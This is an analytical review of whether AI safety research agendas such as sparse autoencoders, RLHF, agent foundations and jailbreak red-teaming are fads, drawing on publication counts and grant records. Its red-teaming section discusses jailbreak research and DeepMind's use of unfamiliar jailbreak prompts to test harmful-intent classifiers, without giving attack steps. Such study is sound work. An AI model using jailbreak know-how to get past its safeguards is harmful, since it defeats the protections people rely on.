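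Minimum counts also affect which topics a method can detect. *Measuring scientific buzz* (2018) ran the algorithm on 74,232 AI papers but considered only keywords that appeared in at least 20 of them. AI control, with nine papers in the three-conference dataset, would not have met that minimum.

Some bursts reflect only changes in wording. In Kleinberg's analysis of database conferences, "data" and "base" burst in the late 1970s largely because many authors still wrote "database" as two words. At the theory conferences, "how" burst between 1982 and 1988, when titles such as "How to generate and exchange secrets" were in fashion. Safety researchers also rename lines of work, so anyone running the algorithm on their papers should first group the names for each one.

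### Other signals of a surge

Kleinberg's method measures how common a topic is. *Early Detection of Research Trends* (2019) cites earlier work that treats novelty as a second mark of an emerging topic, alongside growth. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*, combined the two for more than 100,000 conference papers. They measured novelty by the average publication year of a topic's papers and growth by the yearly rate over two years:

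growth rate = √(papers this year / papers two years ago) − 1

Safety and robustness topics had the steepest growth curves. By the same formula, interpretability papers on arXiv grew 129% a year from 2023 to 2025, not much faster than the whole safety corpus, which grew 107%.

Khanbayov and Kurban tried to predict surges. Their early-warning rule flags a topic that meets four conditions: it first reached three papers a year within the last three years, it grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two yearly intervals, it appears at three or more of the five conferences, and it has between 5 and 300 papers a year. They applied the rule to 223 topics as of 2022 and counted a topic as having surged if its yearly papers at least tripled by 2025.

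The rule flagged 71 topics, of which 19 surged, a precision of 27%. Thirty topics surged in all, so the rule caught 63% of them. Picking topics at random would have been right 13.5% of the time. The rule is therefore about twice as precise as chance, and probably a little less than that in real use, because Khanbayov and Kurban chose its four conditions after looking at past surges, including some from the test years.

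The false alarms included contrastive learning, whose count peaked at 2.1 times its 2022 level, and offline reinforcement learning, which peaked at 1.6 times. Since the conferences grew about 2.3-fold, both topics had a smaller share of papers in 2025 than in 2022. Both are reasonable candidates for fads, although they may simply have matured. The rule also missed interpretability, which grew 4.4-fold, because the term was too old to count as new.

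Khanbayov and Kurban also suggest that researchers should use much the same conditions to choose topics. If many did so, fast growth would attract people to a topic regardless of its importance, and the rule would start to cause the surges it predicts.

Another signal is the share of a topic's authors who have never published on it before. A rush of newcomers may mean that people are following a fashion, but growth alone also produces newcomers. If the number of authors doubles in a year and nobody leaves, half of them are new. How many newcomers are still working on the topic three years later is more informative.

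The other signal is how recent the references are. Authors chasing a trend may cite mainly last year's papers and ignore older work on the same problem. But growth also makes references more recent. Of the arXiv safety papers from 2021 to 2025, 78% date from the last two years, so even an author who cited them at random would cite mostly recent work. Both signals need a comparison with topics that grew equally fast, and nobody seems to have published one for AI safety.

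Diversity describes the field as a whole. If researchers are crowding into a few topics, the distribution of papers should become more uneven. The usual measure is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of topic i. Four topics with 25% each give an entropy of 2 bits. If one topic takes 85% and the others 5% each, entropy drops to 0.85 bits, the same as for 1.8 equally common topics.

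Studies of AI research disagree on whether it is becoming less diverse. Khanbayov and Kurban report that research is concentrating on fewer themes, most clearly at the language conference ACL. *Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that topic entropy stayed near 7.9 bits, which is the diversity of about 240 equally common topics. Different labelling methods may explain part of the disagreement. Khanbayov and Kurban merged different names for the same topic, while *Paper Espresso* used labels that a language model generated freely, so one topic can be counted as several.

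### How fast do topics fade?

*Paper Espresso* may contain the most striking evidence that AI research follows fads. The median topic took eight months to peak and then lost half its prominence within one month.

The platform Paper Espresso summarises AI papers from Hugging Face Daily Papers, a feed on which users vote for papers they find notable. It covers about 2–3% of what appears on arXiv and collected 13,388 papers between May 2023 and April 2026. A language model gave each paper about three topic labels. Du and colleagues defined a topic's prominence as its share of all labels assigned each month. They measured how long each topic took to go from its first appearance to its highest share, and how long that share then took to fall by half (the half-life). They included only topics with at least 15 papers and four active months.

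These thresholds are very low. Fifteen papers over the full 35 months is fewer than one every two months. With such small numbers, chance alone can produce a half-life of one month. A topic that averages two papers a month for 20 months, with random variation but no trend, will typically have about five papers in its best month. The following month will have two or fewer about two-thirds of the time, so the half-life will usually be one month even though interest never changed. The peak is equally likely to fall in any month, so the median time to peak is about ten months, not far from the eight that Du and colleagues found.

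The imaginary topic is a simple null model, which describes what the data would look like if nothing unusual were happening. To show that topics collapse after their peak, Du and colleagues would have to find half-lives shorter than such a model predicts, or get the same result for topics with hundreds of papers. Some established topics did last longer, with half-lives of seven months for instruction tuning and six for 3D reconstruction. Du and colleagues also make a lopsided comparison between a topic's whole rise and only half of its fall.

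The choice of papers also affects what prominence means. Hugging Face users may lose interest in a topic while researchers keep publishing on it at the same rate. *Paper Espresso* is therefore better evidence about attention than about research. It could still help test whether papers follow attention.

Du and colleagues also sort topics into the phases of the Gartner Hype Cycle, a business model in which inflated expectations give way to disappointment and then to steady use. They place large language models in the "Trough of Disillusionment" because the topic's share of papers is well below its peak, even though the number of papers is still growing. The calculation doesn't measure expectations or disappointment. They place mechanistic interpretability on the "Plateau of Productivity", the default for topics that fit no other phase. Khanbayov and Kurban, using conference papers up to 2025,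 classify the same topic as about to surge and suggest it could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027. Neither label is a good reason to call mechanistic interpretability a fad or a success.

### Why a burst may be a discovery

An important discovery also makes a topic's share of papers rise quickly, so a burst alone does not show that a topic is a fad. Many bibliometric studies take bursts as a good sign. *The rise of Mendelian randomization for exploring disease causality*, a study of research that uses genetic differences to find the causes of disease, found bursts for keywords including sleep apnoea and coffee consumption and described them as the field's research frontiers.

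A later fall in the topic's share doesn't prove that it was a fad either. In Kleinberg's analysis of database paper titles, "relational" burst from 1975 to 1989. Relational databases then became so ordinary that authors had little reason to mention them in a title. A topic can also recover. *Analyzing the State of Computer Science Research with the DBLP Discovery Dataset* (2022) describes an analysis by Tattershall and colleagues of 2.6 million computer science documents from 1988 to 2017, in which "neural network" had two peaks. Someone judging the topic between those peaks could easily have concluded that it was a fad.

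Telling a fad from a real advance takes evidence beyond publication counts, such as replication. If independent teams get the same result on other models, it is probably real, though it may still be unimportant. The result should also hold in difficult cases. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which sets out a protocol for checking the quality of alignment papers, reports no worst-case evaluation in the papers it sampled on RLHF and mechanistic interpretability. Their findings may still be right, but it is unclear whether they hold in the hardest cases.

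Use in practice is better evidence that a method works, especially if engineers keep using it when they have no paper to write. For example, a company might run an interpretability tool before every release because it catches problems that cheaper tests miss. The comparison matters because companies can follow fashions too. Much of this evidence will be in software and company documents, so a topic may disappear from journals around the time it becomes useful.

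Negative results help explain why a topic declined. Suppose two methods each fall from 10% of safety papers to 2%. Most researchers dropped the first within a year, after three teams showed that it was no better than a much simpler technique. Nobody published evidence against the second, but the researchers using it moved on when a new kind of model came out. Both methods fit the definition of a fad, but the researchers who dropped the first were responding to evidence, and they may have had good reasons to try it. The second looks more like a fashion, unless the new model had made the method obsolete.

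Even then, a lack of published negative results is weak evidence, because researchers often leave failed experiments unpublished. An investigator would need to ask researchers who left the topic why they left. It is also too early to apply these tests to topics that surged in 2025, because replications take time and a share that has just peaked may rise again.

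## Which AI safety agendas rose and fell, and were they fads?

The mix of safety papers at large conferences changed a great deal between 2020 and 2025, but no major group of topics shrank in number of papers. *Whose Safety?* reports the changes as percentages. It found 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, so a group's share could fall even as its number of papers grew.

| Topic group | 2020 | 2025 |
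|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and monitoring | 19 papers (55.9%) | About 417 (32.5%) |
| Attacks, defences, alignment training and evaluations | 6 (18%) | About 770 (60%) |
| Agent foundations and alignment theory | 6 (17.6%) | 8 (0.6%) |
| Everything else | 3 (9%) | About 90 (7%) |

Interpretability's output grew 22-fold even as its share fell. The mix of AI ethics papers at the same conferences stayed steady, with fairness near 40% and privacy near 22%. But ethics began the period with 318 papers, so chance affected its shares much less than safety's.

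The histories of four agendas show how far each one fits the definition of a fad.

### Sparse autoencoders

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations. A single number in the list usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts, which makes the lists hard to read. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few recognisable parts, called features. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give the usual form. An encoder turns the activations h into a list of feature strengths z, and a decoder tries to rebuild h from that list:

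ĥ = b + Dz

Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and b is a constant. Training looks for the encoder and decoder that minimise

loss = average of [ ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × Ω(z) ]

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Suppose a sentence about French courts activates only a "French" feature with strength 2 and a "law" feature with strength 3. The rebuilt activations are then b plus twice the French direction plus three times the law direction. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it, and can raise or lower its strength to see how the model's answers change.

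The loss rewards accurate reconstruction with few features. It does not measure whether the model itself uses those features, and most of the later problems came from that omission.

Work in 2023 and 2024 showed that sparse autoencoders could find features people could understand in real language models. In 2024 Anthropic scaled the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, and released a version of the chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had amplified one feature. Other teams published trained sparse autoencoders for open models, so newcomers no longer had to train their own.

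The arXiv counts of interpretability papers include work on sparse autoencoders but do not count it separately. The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues gives a rough idea of how the amount of research on the method has changed. It covers 138 studies, and its reference list has about 20 items from 2024, about 50 from 2025 and nearly 60 from 2026, even though the survey appeared that October. Surveys favour recent work, and some of the items concern other methods, but the list shows no sign of a collapse.

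#### The negative results

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, published the best-known negative result in 2025. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were going to help with ambitious goals later, they should already do something useful that other methods could not. They tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in a user's prompt, including when the prompt looked unlike anything in the training data.

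The rival method was a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the activations. The team compared it with classifiers that could use only a few features from a sparse autoencoder. They trained the classifiers on 4,046 labelled prompts, then tested how well the classifiers generalised to 3,850 examples from different datasets, with unfamiliar jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards).

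The linear probe was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, it fit the data and did well on similar new prompts, but was clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when it used the autoencoder's rebuilt activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost relevant information.

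The team then deprioritized research on the fundamentals of sparse autoencoders and speculated that the field was "over-invested" in them. It did not call the method useless. Sparse autoencoders had helped the team notice accidental differences, such as formatting, between its harmful and harmless prompts that a classifier could have exploited.

The team also cited disappointing results on unlearning (removing knowledge from a model), steering and other kinds of probing, so the decision did not rest on one experiment. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), for example, found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders at several tasks where the autoencoders had first looked promising, including spotting bad data. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the same researchers, who had wanted sparse autoencoders to win, recall being "initially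 tricked" by good results that disappeared once they looked hard for a strong alternative. The Kantamneni paper was not a fully independent replication, though, because two of its five authors also worked on the DeepMind post.

More independent evidence came from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), which tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. The autoencoders explained 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 9% of the true features. On real activations, autoencoders with partly random features or activation patterns matched fully trained ones on interpretability. Five of the paper's six authors had published work in 2025 that used sparse autoencoders to look for reasoning features, so they had no obvious interest in discrediting the method.

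Results like the 9% depend on the sparse autoencoder's settings. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another artificial test, in which a common design recovered 98.4% of the features when it could use 20 at a time and 23.4% when it could use 50. With a real language model, nobody knows the true features, so nobody can check whether the settings are right.

The survey also reports a test of two ways to make a model answer in a chosen language. Steering the raw activations scored 84.5, while steering through a sparse autoencoder scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole difference.

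#### The defence

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, replied that the DeepMind experiment tested the wrong thing. He argued that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not produce classifiers that generalise better than a linear probe. Whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few human concepts is a separate question, and if it doesn't, the result counts against interpretability more generally.

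Marks preferred tests in which success depends partly on a person understanding the features. In earlier work, he and others studied a classifier that was meant to recognise people's professions but had learned to rely on gender. They identified the features connected with gender and removed them, without needing labelled data that separated gender from profession. He conceded that deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, which made the task less impressive, but he still thought interpretability could solve harder versions of it.

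Another participant in the discussion objected that a linear probe trained on examples of a known concept is close to the ideal tool for finding that concept, so the features were never likely to beat it. They suggested that the features might instead reflect a slightly different concept of harmful intent that the model learned, and that a fairer test would be whether the features predict the model's behaviour.

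These replies weaken the claim that the experiment refuted sparse autoencoders, but they do less to justify the amount of work done on the method. A member of the DeepMind team answered that people cared about detecting harmful intent, and that if the method were as good as hoped, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases." Marks himself accepted that people who had expected a complete and accurate account of a model's computation probably had "a big update to make."

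By 2026 the two sides' positions were close. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda (2025) explained that his DeepMind team now preferred work it could check against practical tasks on current models over complete reverse-engineering. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still called sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool" in June and presented a new variant. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a linear probe when the target is known, and consider sparse autoencoders more attractive for discovering concepts not specified in advance.

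Sparse autoencoders were therefore oversold, but the evidence does not support calling them a fad. Researchers had a plausible reason to try them, published the failures and kept the method for a narrower purpose. DeepMind changed direction, as researchers should when a promising method disappoints. The papers that continue to appear are harder to judge, because some test the method's limits and others may apply it to tasks where a linear probe would do better.

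### Learning from human feedback

In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers from a model, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The usual formula turns the difference between two answers' scores into a probability:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The developers then train the original model to produce answers with high scores. Newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons.

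Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues demonstrated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017 on video games and simulated robots. OpenAI later used it to make language models follow instructions, and then to train ChatGPT. An arXiv search for RLHF and related terms found 25 papers in 2021, 43 in 2022, 275 in 2023, 1,010 in 2024 and 1,777 in 2025. The largest proportional increase, more than sixfold, came in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release.

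RLHF and its successors became a standard part of training commercial chatbots. Developers use them because they make a model more useful, and would presumably continue even if research papers on them stopped. Judged by the publication curves alone, RLHF would look like the likelier fad, because the 71-fold rise in RLHF papers is far steeper than the rise in interpretability papers.

Many of these papers are probably not about safety. Alignment training makes up 18.2% of the conference safety papers in *Whose Safety?*. The same share of the 3,813 safety papers found on arXiv in 2025 would be about 700 papers, well under half of the 1,777. This estimate is rough because the two sources may have different mixes of topics. Still, much of the growth seems to come from people who want better chatbots, so it shouldn't all be counted as a shift in safety researchers' priorities.

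RLHF is not a fad, since its share of papers hasn't clearly fallen and it has become standard practice. But its commercial success is weaker evidence about safety, because companies have good reason to adopt a method that makes answers more helpful and polite, whether or not it would restrain a much more capable model. Human raters also reward answers that only look right, and may do so more often as tasks get harder to check. Researchers work on scalable oversight largely because of this weakness.

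The word "RLHF" may eventually disappear from paper titles, as "relational" did from the titles of database papers. A later count of titles could then show a steep rise and fall for a method that almost every developer still uses.

### Agent foundations

Agent foundations had the sharpest fall in *Whose Safety?*, from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Its share fell because the rest of the field grew, not because researchers published less. There were about six agent foundations papers in 2020, roughly six a year over the next four years, and about eight in 2025, for a total of 37.

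Agent foundations' starting share is also very uncertain because the 2020 data include only 34 papers. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 34%, and moving two papers to another category would lower the share from 17.6% to 11.8%. *Whose Safety?* marks shares for years with fewer than 50 papers as unstable. Even 8% is far above the later 0.6%, so the share did fall, but readers shouldn't rely much on the exact 2020 figure. Agent foundations would have needed about 226 papers in 2025 to keep a 17.6% share.

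The comparison with all accepted papers is less dramatic:

2020: 6 / 6,946 ≈ 0.09%

2025: 8 / 20,160 ≈ 0.04%

The share roughly halved, but with so few papers, chance could easily produce a drop that large. The conference data are therefore little evidence that researchers abandoned the subject.

The history of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the institution most closely associated with this agenda, is better evidence. MIRI turned to the mathematics of idealised agents in 2013, studying questions such as how an agent should make decisions or reason about things it has not had time to compute. In 2024 it moved from technical research to communications and policy, with the main problems still unsolved. By then newcomers could experiment on language models, and most had little reason to start with a theory that did not depend on how those models work.

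Some work continues outside the conferences. A yearly review of technical safety research that also covers the Alignment Forum lists 10 outputs on agent foundations for 2025, with more under related theoretical headings, and 44 on sparse autoencoders and similar methods. These counts don't measure effort, because a single proof can take as long as several experiments.

The number of agent foundations papers is flat in these data, so the agenda does not qualify as a fad here, though the data begin too late to show any early surge. Researchers may have neglected the subject because other problems were easier to study (streetlighting), or they may have rightly left it because the theory was not making progress or had little to do with real AI systems. To decide between these explanations, an investigator would need to judge whether the theory had begun to answer questions that experiments could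 not.

### Jailbreaks and red-teaming

*Whose Safety?* reports yearly shares only for broad groups, so it does not show how red-teaming, which accounts for 422 of its papers, changed from year to year. The groups that contain attacks, defences, alignment training and evaluations grew from about six papers to 770.

Part of the apparent novelty comes from how safety is defined. Researchers were already publishing many attacks on image classifiers before ChatGPT, but *Whose Safety?* leaves such work out of its safety count. Researchers who switched from attacking image classifiers to attacking chatbots therefore entered the count, though their work had changed little. Another count, of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, included more of the older research and found that adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022.

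In a 2025 essay, *Do Not Write That Jailbreak Paper*, language model security researcher Javier Rando argued against many of the new papers. Rando said jailbreak research was coming to resemble the ImageNet competition, in which teams tried to beat one another's scores at recognising images. Researchers already know that the usual target models can be broken, so another way of breaking them, or a slightly higher success rate, may add little to our understanding of security. Rando wanted researchers to concentrate on work that could uncover new kinds of vulnerability.

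Rando, Jie Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr made a broader argument the same year in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. Years of research had made slow progress even on toy problems, such as stopping tiny changes to an image from fooling a classifier. They argued that the problems are less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate with language models. It is easy to check whether a classifier has mistaken a cat for a dog, but people can disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. They warned that another decade of such work might produce little meaningful progress.

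This criticism is mainly that researchers raise a score without learning much, which resembles metric gaming more than a fad. The problem may be important even if many of the papers are not. Red-teaming abstracts also mention harm to people more often than interpretability abstracts do (22% versus 2%), though an author can easily add such a sentence.

The best reason to continue research on attacks is that models keep changing. A safeguard that stops every published attack on one model may fail on its successor. A model that can send emails or run programs can do damage that a chatbot cannot, so developers need to test it before attackers do. Testing defences also requires strong attacks, since a developer who tries only easy ones will conclude that a weak defence works.

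DeepMind's experiment on sparse autoencoders is a small example. Smith and colleagues trained their classifiers on prompts that used some known jailbreaks and tested them on prompts that used others. Without those jailbreaks, the test would have been much easier, and the team might have missed part of the difference between the two methods. But the experiment needed only six jailbreaks, so it does not justify hundreds of papers.

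Red-teaming is not a fad at this point, because the problem remains and there is no sign that the topic's share has fallen. Rando's complaint can still be right about many individual papers. A paper that defeats a defence its makers believed was strong, or explains a weakness that persists in later models, adds much more than one that reports a higher success rate against an old, poorly defended model. Both kinds count equally in publication data.

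### Why similar curves earned different verdicts

None of the four agendas has gone through a clear rise and fall. Agent foundations lost most of its share of papers, but its number of papers did not fall. The other three were growing in the latest figures or at least showed no sign of decline. The spread of large language models shaped all four histories by giving researchers in every agenda except agent foundations something new to study.

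Steep growth is also common in AI research outside safety. Khanbayov and Kurban found that conference papers on diffusion models, which generate images, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. Papers with "language model" among their keywords rose from fewer than 340 a year to 3,720 over the same period. Reinforcement learning grew much more smoothly. A sudden jump therefore often means that a new technique has started to work, but we can't tell from the curve whether it will keep working.

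The verdicts differ because the agendas faced different tests. RLHF was tested on whether it improved products that companies were selling, and it did. Sparse autoencoders were compared with an alternative that needs less compute, and they did worse on several tasks. A jailbreak paper can succeed by breaking a model already known to be weak, so its success is little evidence that anyone learned something. Agent foundations has no agreed test, so it is hard to judge whether the researchers who continue with it are being patient or stubborn.

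These verdicts could change. For example, there would be a much stronger case that researchers were following fashion if papers on sparse autoencoders kept increasing for tasks where linear probes do better, then stopped when another method became popular.

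## Does AI safety research follow the money?

The LessWrong history of the field, which supplied the arXiv counts of interpretability papers, also compares each topic's funding with its number of arXiv papers. Its author recorded 79 itemised grants worth $763.6 million, assigned most of the money to topics, and concluded that funding and research almost never arrive together.

### What the grant records cover

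The author kept grants apart from venture capital, because investors expect a return.

| Type of money | Recorded total | Largest sources |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | $415 million | Open Philanthropy ($177 million), Survival and Flourishing Fund ($144 million), Future of Life Institute ($39 million) |
| Government | $339 million | UK AI Security Institute ($159 million), the British research agency ARIA ($74 million), Canada's AI safety institute ($36.5 million) |
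| Companies | $9 million | AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body |
| Venture capital, counted separately | $268 million | Protect AI ($108.5 million), Goodfire ($50 million), HiddenLayer ($50 million) |

About half of the $763.6 million isn't made up of itemised grants, which should be payments of known amounts to known recipients. The $144 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund is a sum of yearly totals. Another $255 million or so consists of programme budgets that the British, Canadian and Australian governments announced, in some cases for four or five years ahead.

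The list is also far from complete. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, reports committing $519 million to AI safety in 2024 and 2025, about three times what the history lists for the funder over a decade.

The division by topic is even less reliable. The largest category, at $326.1 million, is field-building, which includes fellowships, regranting funds and some large government programmes. A fellow may later write about interpretability, but the money is still counted as field-building. Another $83.6 million has no specific safety topic. So for more than half of the money, the records don't show which problem the researchers worked on.

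### Papers per dollar

To compare topics, the author calculated how many papers each one would have if it produced them at the field's average rate:

expected papers = field's average papers per dollar × topic's grant money

gap = log₂ (actual papers / expected papers)

A gap of 0 means that a topic has as many papers as expected from its funding. A gap of 1 means twice as many, and −1 means half as many. If the field averages ten papers per $1 million, a topic with $2 million would be expected to have 20 papers. If it has 80, which is four times as many, its gap is log₂ 4, or 2.

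Interpretability had the largest gap, at 5.2, which means it had about 37 times as many papers as its funding would predict. It received only $1.04 million in itemised grants, which would have produced about 33 papers at the field's average rate, but the arXiv search found roughly 1,200 from 2020 to 2025. Taken at face value, this is evidence against the charge that researchers follow grants, because they wrote many papers on a topic that grantmakers had hardly funded.

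Evaluations research was close to the field's average in productivity per dollar. The history has no itemised funding for evaluations before 2024 and $96.7 million from then on, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. More than half of that is the budgets of Canada's and Australia's safety institutes, which cover five and four years respectively. Counting only two years of each budget would cut the total to about $65 million and make evaluations look almost one and a half times as productive.

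Governance, scalable oversight and agent foundations all had fewer papers than expected from their funding. This is partly because of how papers were counted. Much governance research never appears on arXiv, and the term "agent foundations" is much newer than the research it describes, so a search for it misses early work.

The history also reports that governance grants rose 46-fold, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. The yearly figures it quotes omit 2019, when Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to found the Georgetown centre that now runs ETO. Spreading that grant evenly over 2019 to 2023 adds $11 million a year, which reduces the growth in governance funding between 2020 and 2023 from 12-fold to about 2.4-fold.

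### Testing the interpretability result

A total of $1.04 million is so small that almost any omission changes the result. The table below shows the result with some plausible omissions added back. Each row keeps the number of papers fixed and takes the field's total funding to be the $680 million that the author assigned to topics, plus the money added in that row.

| Money counted for interpretability | Topic total | Actual papers / expected papers | Gap |
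|---|---|---|---|
| Itemised grants only | $1.04 million | 36.9 | 5.2 |
| Plus $5 million of unrecorded grants | $6.0 million | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| Plus 5% of the field-building money | $17.3 million | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Plus the investment in Goodfire | $51.0 million | 0.8 | −0.3 |

Each row adds one item to the original $1.04 million. Adding only the $50 million invested in Goodfire, an interpretability startup, moves the topic from the field's most extreme surplus of papers relative to funding to a slight shortfall. The author had a sound reason to leave it out, since investors are paying for a business as well as research, and much of the money will fund future work. So 0.8 is no better an estimate than 37. A ratio that changes by a factor of 46 because of one entry can't show whether interpretability has too many papers for its funding.

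Salaries and computing at AI companies are missing, and they probably matter more than Goodfire. A company that employed 20 interpretability researchers and spent $500,000 a year on each, including computing, would spend $40 million in four years. That alone would bring the ratio down to about 1. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both have interpretability teams, and neither team's budget appears in a grants database. University salaries and PhD stipends are also missing.

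The history lists no itemised grants for red-teaming or for reward modelling, the agenda that became RLHF. The formula divides by the expected number of papers, which would be zero for these two agendas, so the comparison excludes both. Yet papers on RLHF increased even faster than papers on interpretability. If funding drove that growth, most of that funding is missing from these records.

### What companies and universities study

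Company budgets are private, so the nearest substitute is to check whether company researchers publish on different topics from academics. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with six American universities, including Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. They collected papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 from OpenAlex, an open index of research, and added work from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They then used a language model to identify the papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight topics. They reported 1,178 safety and reliability papers out of 9,439.

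If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, it counted as half a paper for OpenAI. With credit for joint work divided this way, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Company researchers concentrated on alignment training and on testing models, while research on ethics and bias came almost entirely from universities.

A commercial explanation fits this pattern well. Alignment training makes a chatbot more pleasant to use, while a paper showing that a chatbot is biased or addictive could help someone suing the company that sells it. But access to resources could also explain the pattern. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) describes how AI research has shifted to private laboratories with privileged access to data, computing and engineers. Someone who works beside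 a team training a large model may study alignment training because they have the means to do so.

Strauss and colleagues were most concerned about how little research deals with AI systems after their release. They searched titles and abstracts for words connected with eight high-risk areas, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, and found them in only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers.

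The gap comes mainly from medicine, misinformation and finance. Medicine and misinformation each account for about 1.5% of university papers, but only about 0.6% and 0.5% of company papers. Finance accounts for 1.0% of university papers and 0.6% of company papers. Companies published relatively more on accuracy, which covers hallucinations and coding errors and accounts for about 1.6% of their papers and 0.8% of university papers. The other four areas have too few papers for the differences to mean much. Inaccuracy is the fault most likely to annoy paying customers, so companies' greater attention to it is what one would expect if commercial incentives affected their choices, but they did not publish relatively less than universities on every other risk.

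However, a keyword is a poor sign that a paper is about a deployed system. A paper that tests a language model on old financial reports would count, even if no bank had ever used the model. Also, only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers were about safety.

Strauss and colleagues also checked more directly, using two language models to identify which papers on testing and evaluation dealt substantively with AI in use. Only about 15% to 35% did, and the share was roughly the same for universities and companies. If both groups neglect deployed systems equally, company incentives can't be the whole explanation. Academics usually can't see the records of how people use a commercial chatbot, while companies can see them but have reasons not to publish what they find.

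The sample has other weak points. Six leading American universities don't represent academia as a whole, and the keyword filter favours research on language models. Strauss and colleagues did not collect papers from Meta's website or include the safety documents that accompany new models, and 92 papers had no abstract for the model to read. They also mention that Google DeepMind may be publishing less for competitive reasons, so its papers may not reflect what its staff study.

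The study's breakdown lists 8,261 papers under "all generative AI", but the total reaches 9,439 only if the 1,178 safety papers are added. The 8,261 are therefore most likely the papers on other subjects. If so, the safety shares before credit is divided would be 15% for companies and 12% for universities, close to the published 16% and 12%.

In the peer-reviewed version, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2026) cite commercial imperatives and concerns about existential risk as causes of the declining attention to problems such as bias. That may be right, but the data record where authors worked, not why they chose a topic. Knowing an author's employer also doesn't establish who funded the work, since companies fund some university research.

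### Which came first?

Even complete records of funding and papers would not show which caused the other. Suppose grants for a topic rise from $1 million to $5 million in a year, and papers rise from 40 to 200. These figures would be the same whether the grants attracted researchers or the first 40 papers were so promising that they attracted the grants.

Funders' accounts suggest that they often follow researchers. Open Philanthropy chose the topics for its 2025 call with its technical advisers, so some researchers influenced the funding before it could affect what others studied. Coefficient Giving attributes its recent growth partly to rapid progress in AI, which also gives researchers new reasons to change topics. *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics* (2020) notes that funding agencies generally direct money to the topics they consider most promising.

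Other funders look for neglected topics. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied calls for proposals on particular topics from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research. In an online appendix, Myers describes NIH staff choosing these topics by looking for gaps in their portfolio, and also discusses the role of lobbying. A funder that fills gaps gives the most money to topics with few papers, so funding and paper counts would look unrelated or even negatively correlated, even if every grant changed what someone studied.

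Comparing funded with unfunded researchers has the same problem. As *Political Hegemony, Imitation Isomorphism, and Project Familiarity* (2024) points out, agencies often choose people for their past productivity or their potential. If grant winners later publish more on a topic, they might have done so without the grant.

Timing is weaker evidence that research follows money than it seems. In the LessWrong history, funding for AI control starts in 2021, before papers on the topic take off. Much of it is the $25.4 million that Open Philanthropy gave between 2021 and 2023 to Redwood Research, a nonprofit founded in 2021. But the history dates Redwood's formal control agenda only to 2023. The early grants may have paid for the thinking that led to that agenda, or they may have paid for something else and been labeled as control funding later.

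For evaluations, the order is reversed. ARC Evals, an early organisation that tested models for dangerous abilities, appeared in 2022, two years before the first itemised grant for the topic. It must have had money to pay its staff before then, so funding may have started well before it was itemised.

### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

Economists have studied this question in other sciences with better records. Myers used the NIH calls to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics, and found that even a small change required a substantial amount. A 2018 version of the study estimated that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which it called a qualitatively small difference, took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The abstract of that version appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). The abstract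 of the published version gives no such figure.

Scientists mostly applied to calls that resembled their earlier work, and the size of the award mattered much less. The American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), reports that being in the top percentile for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

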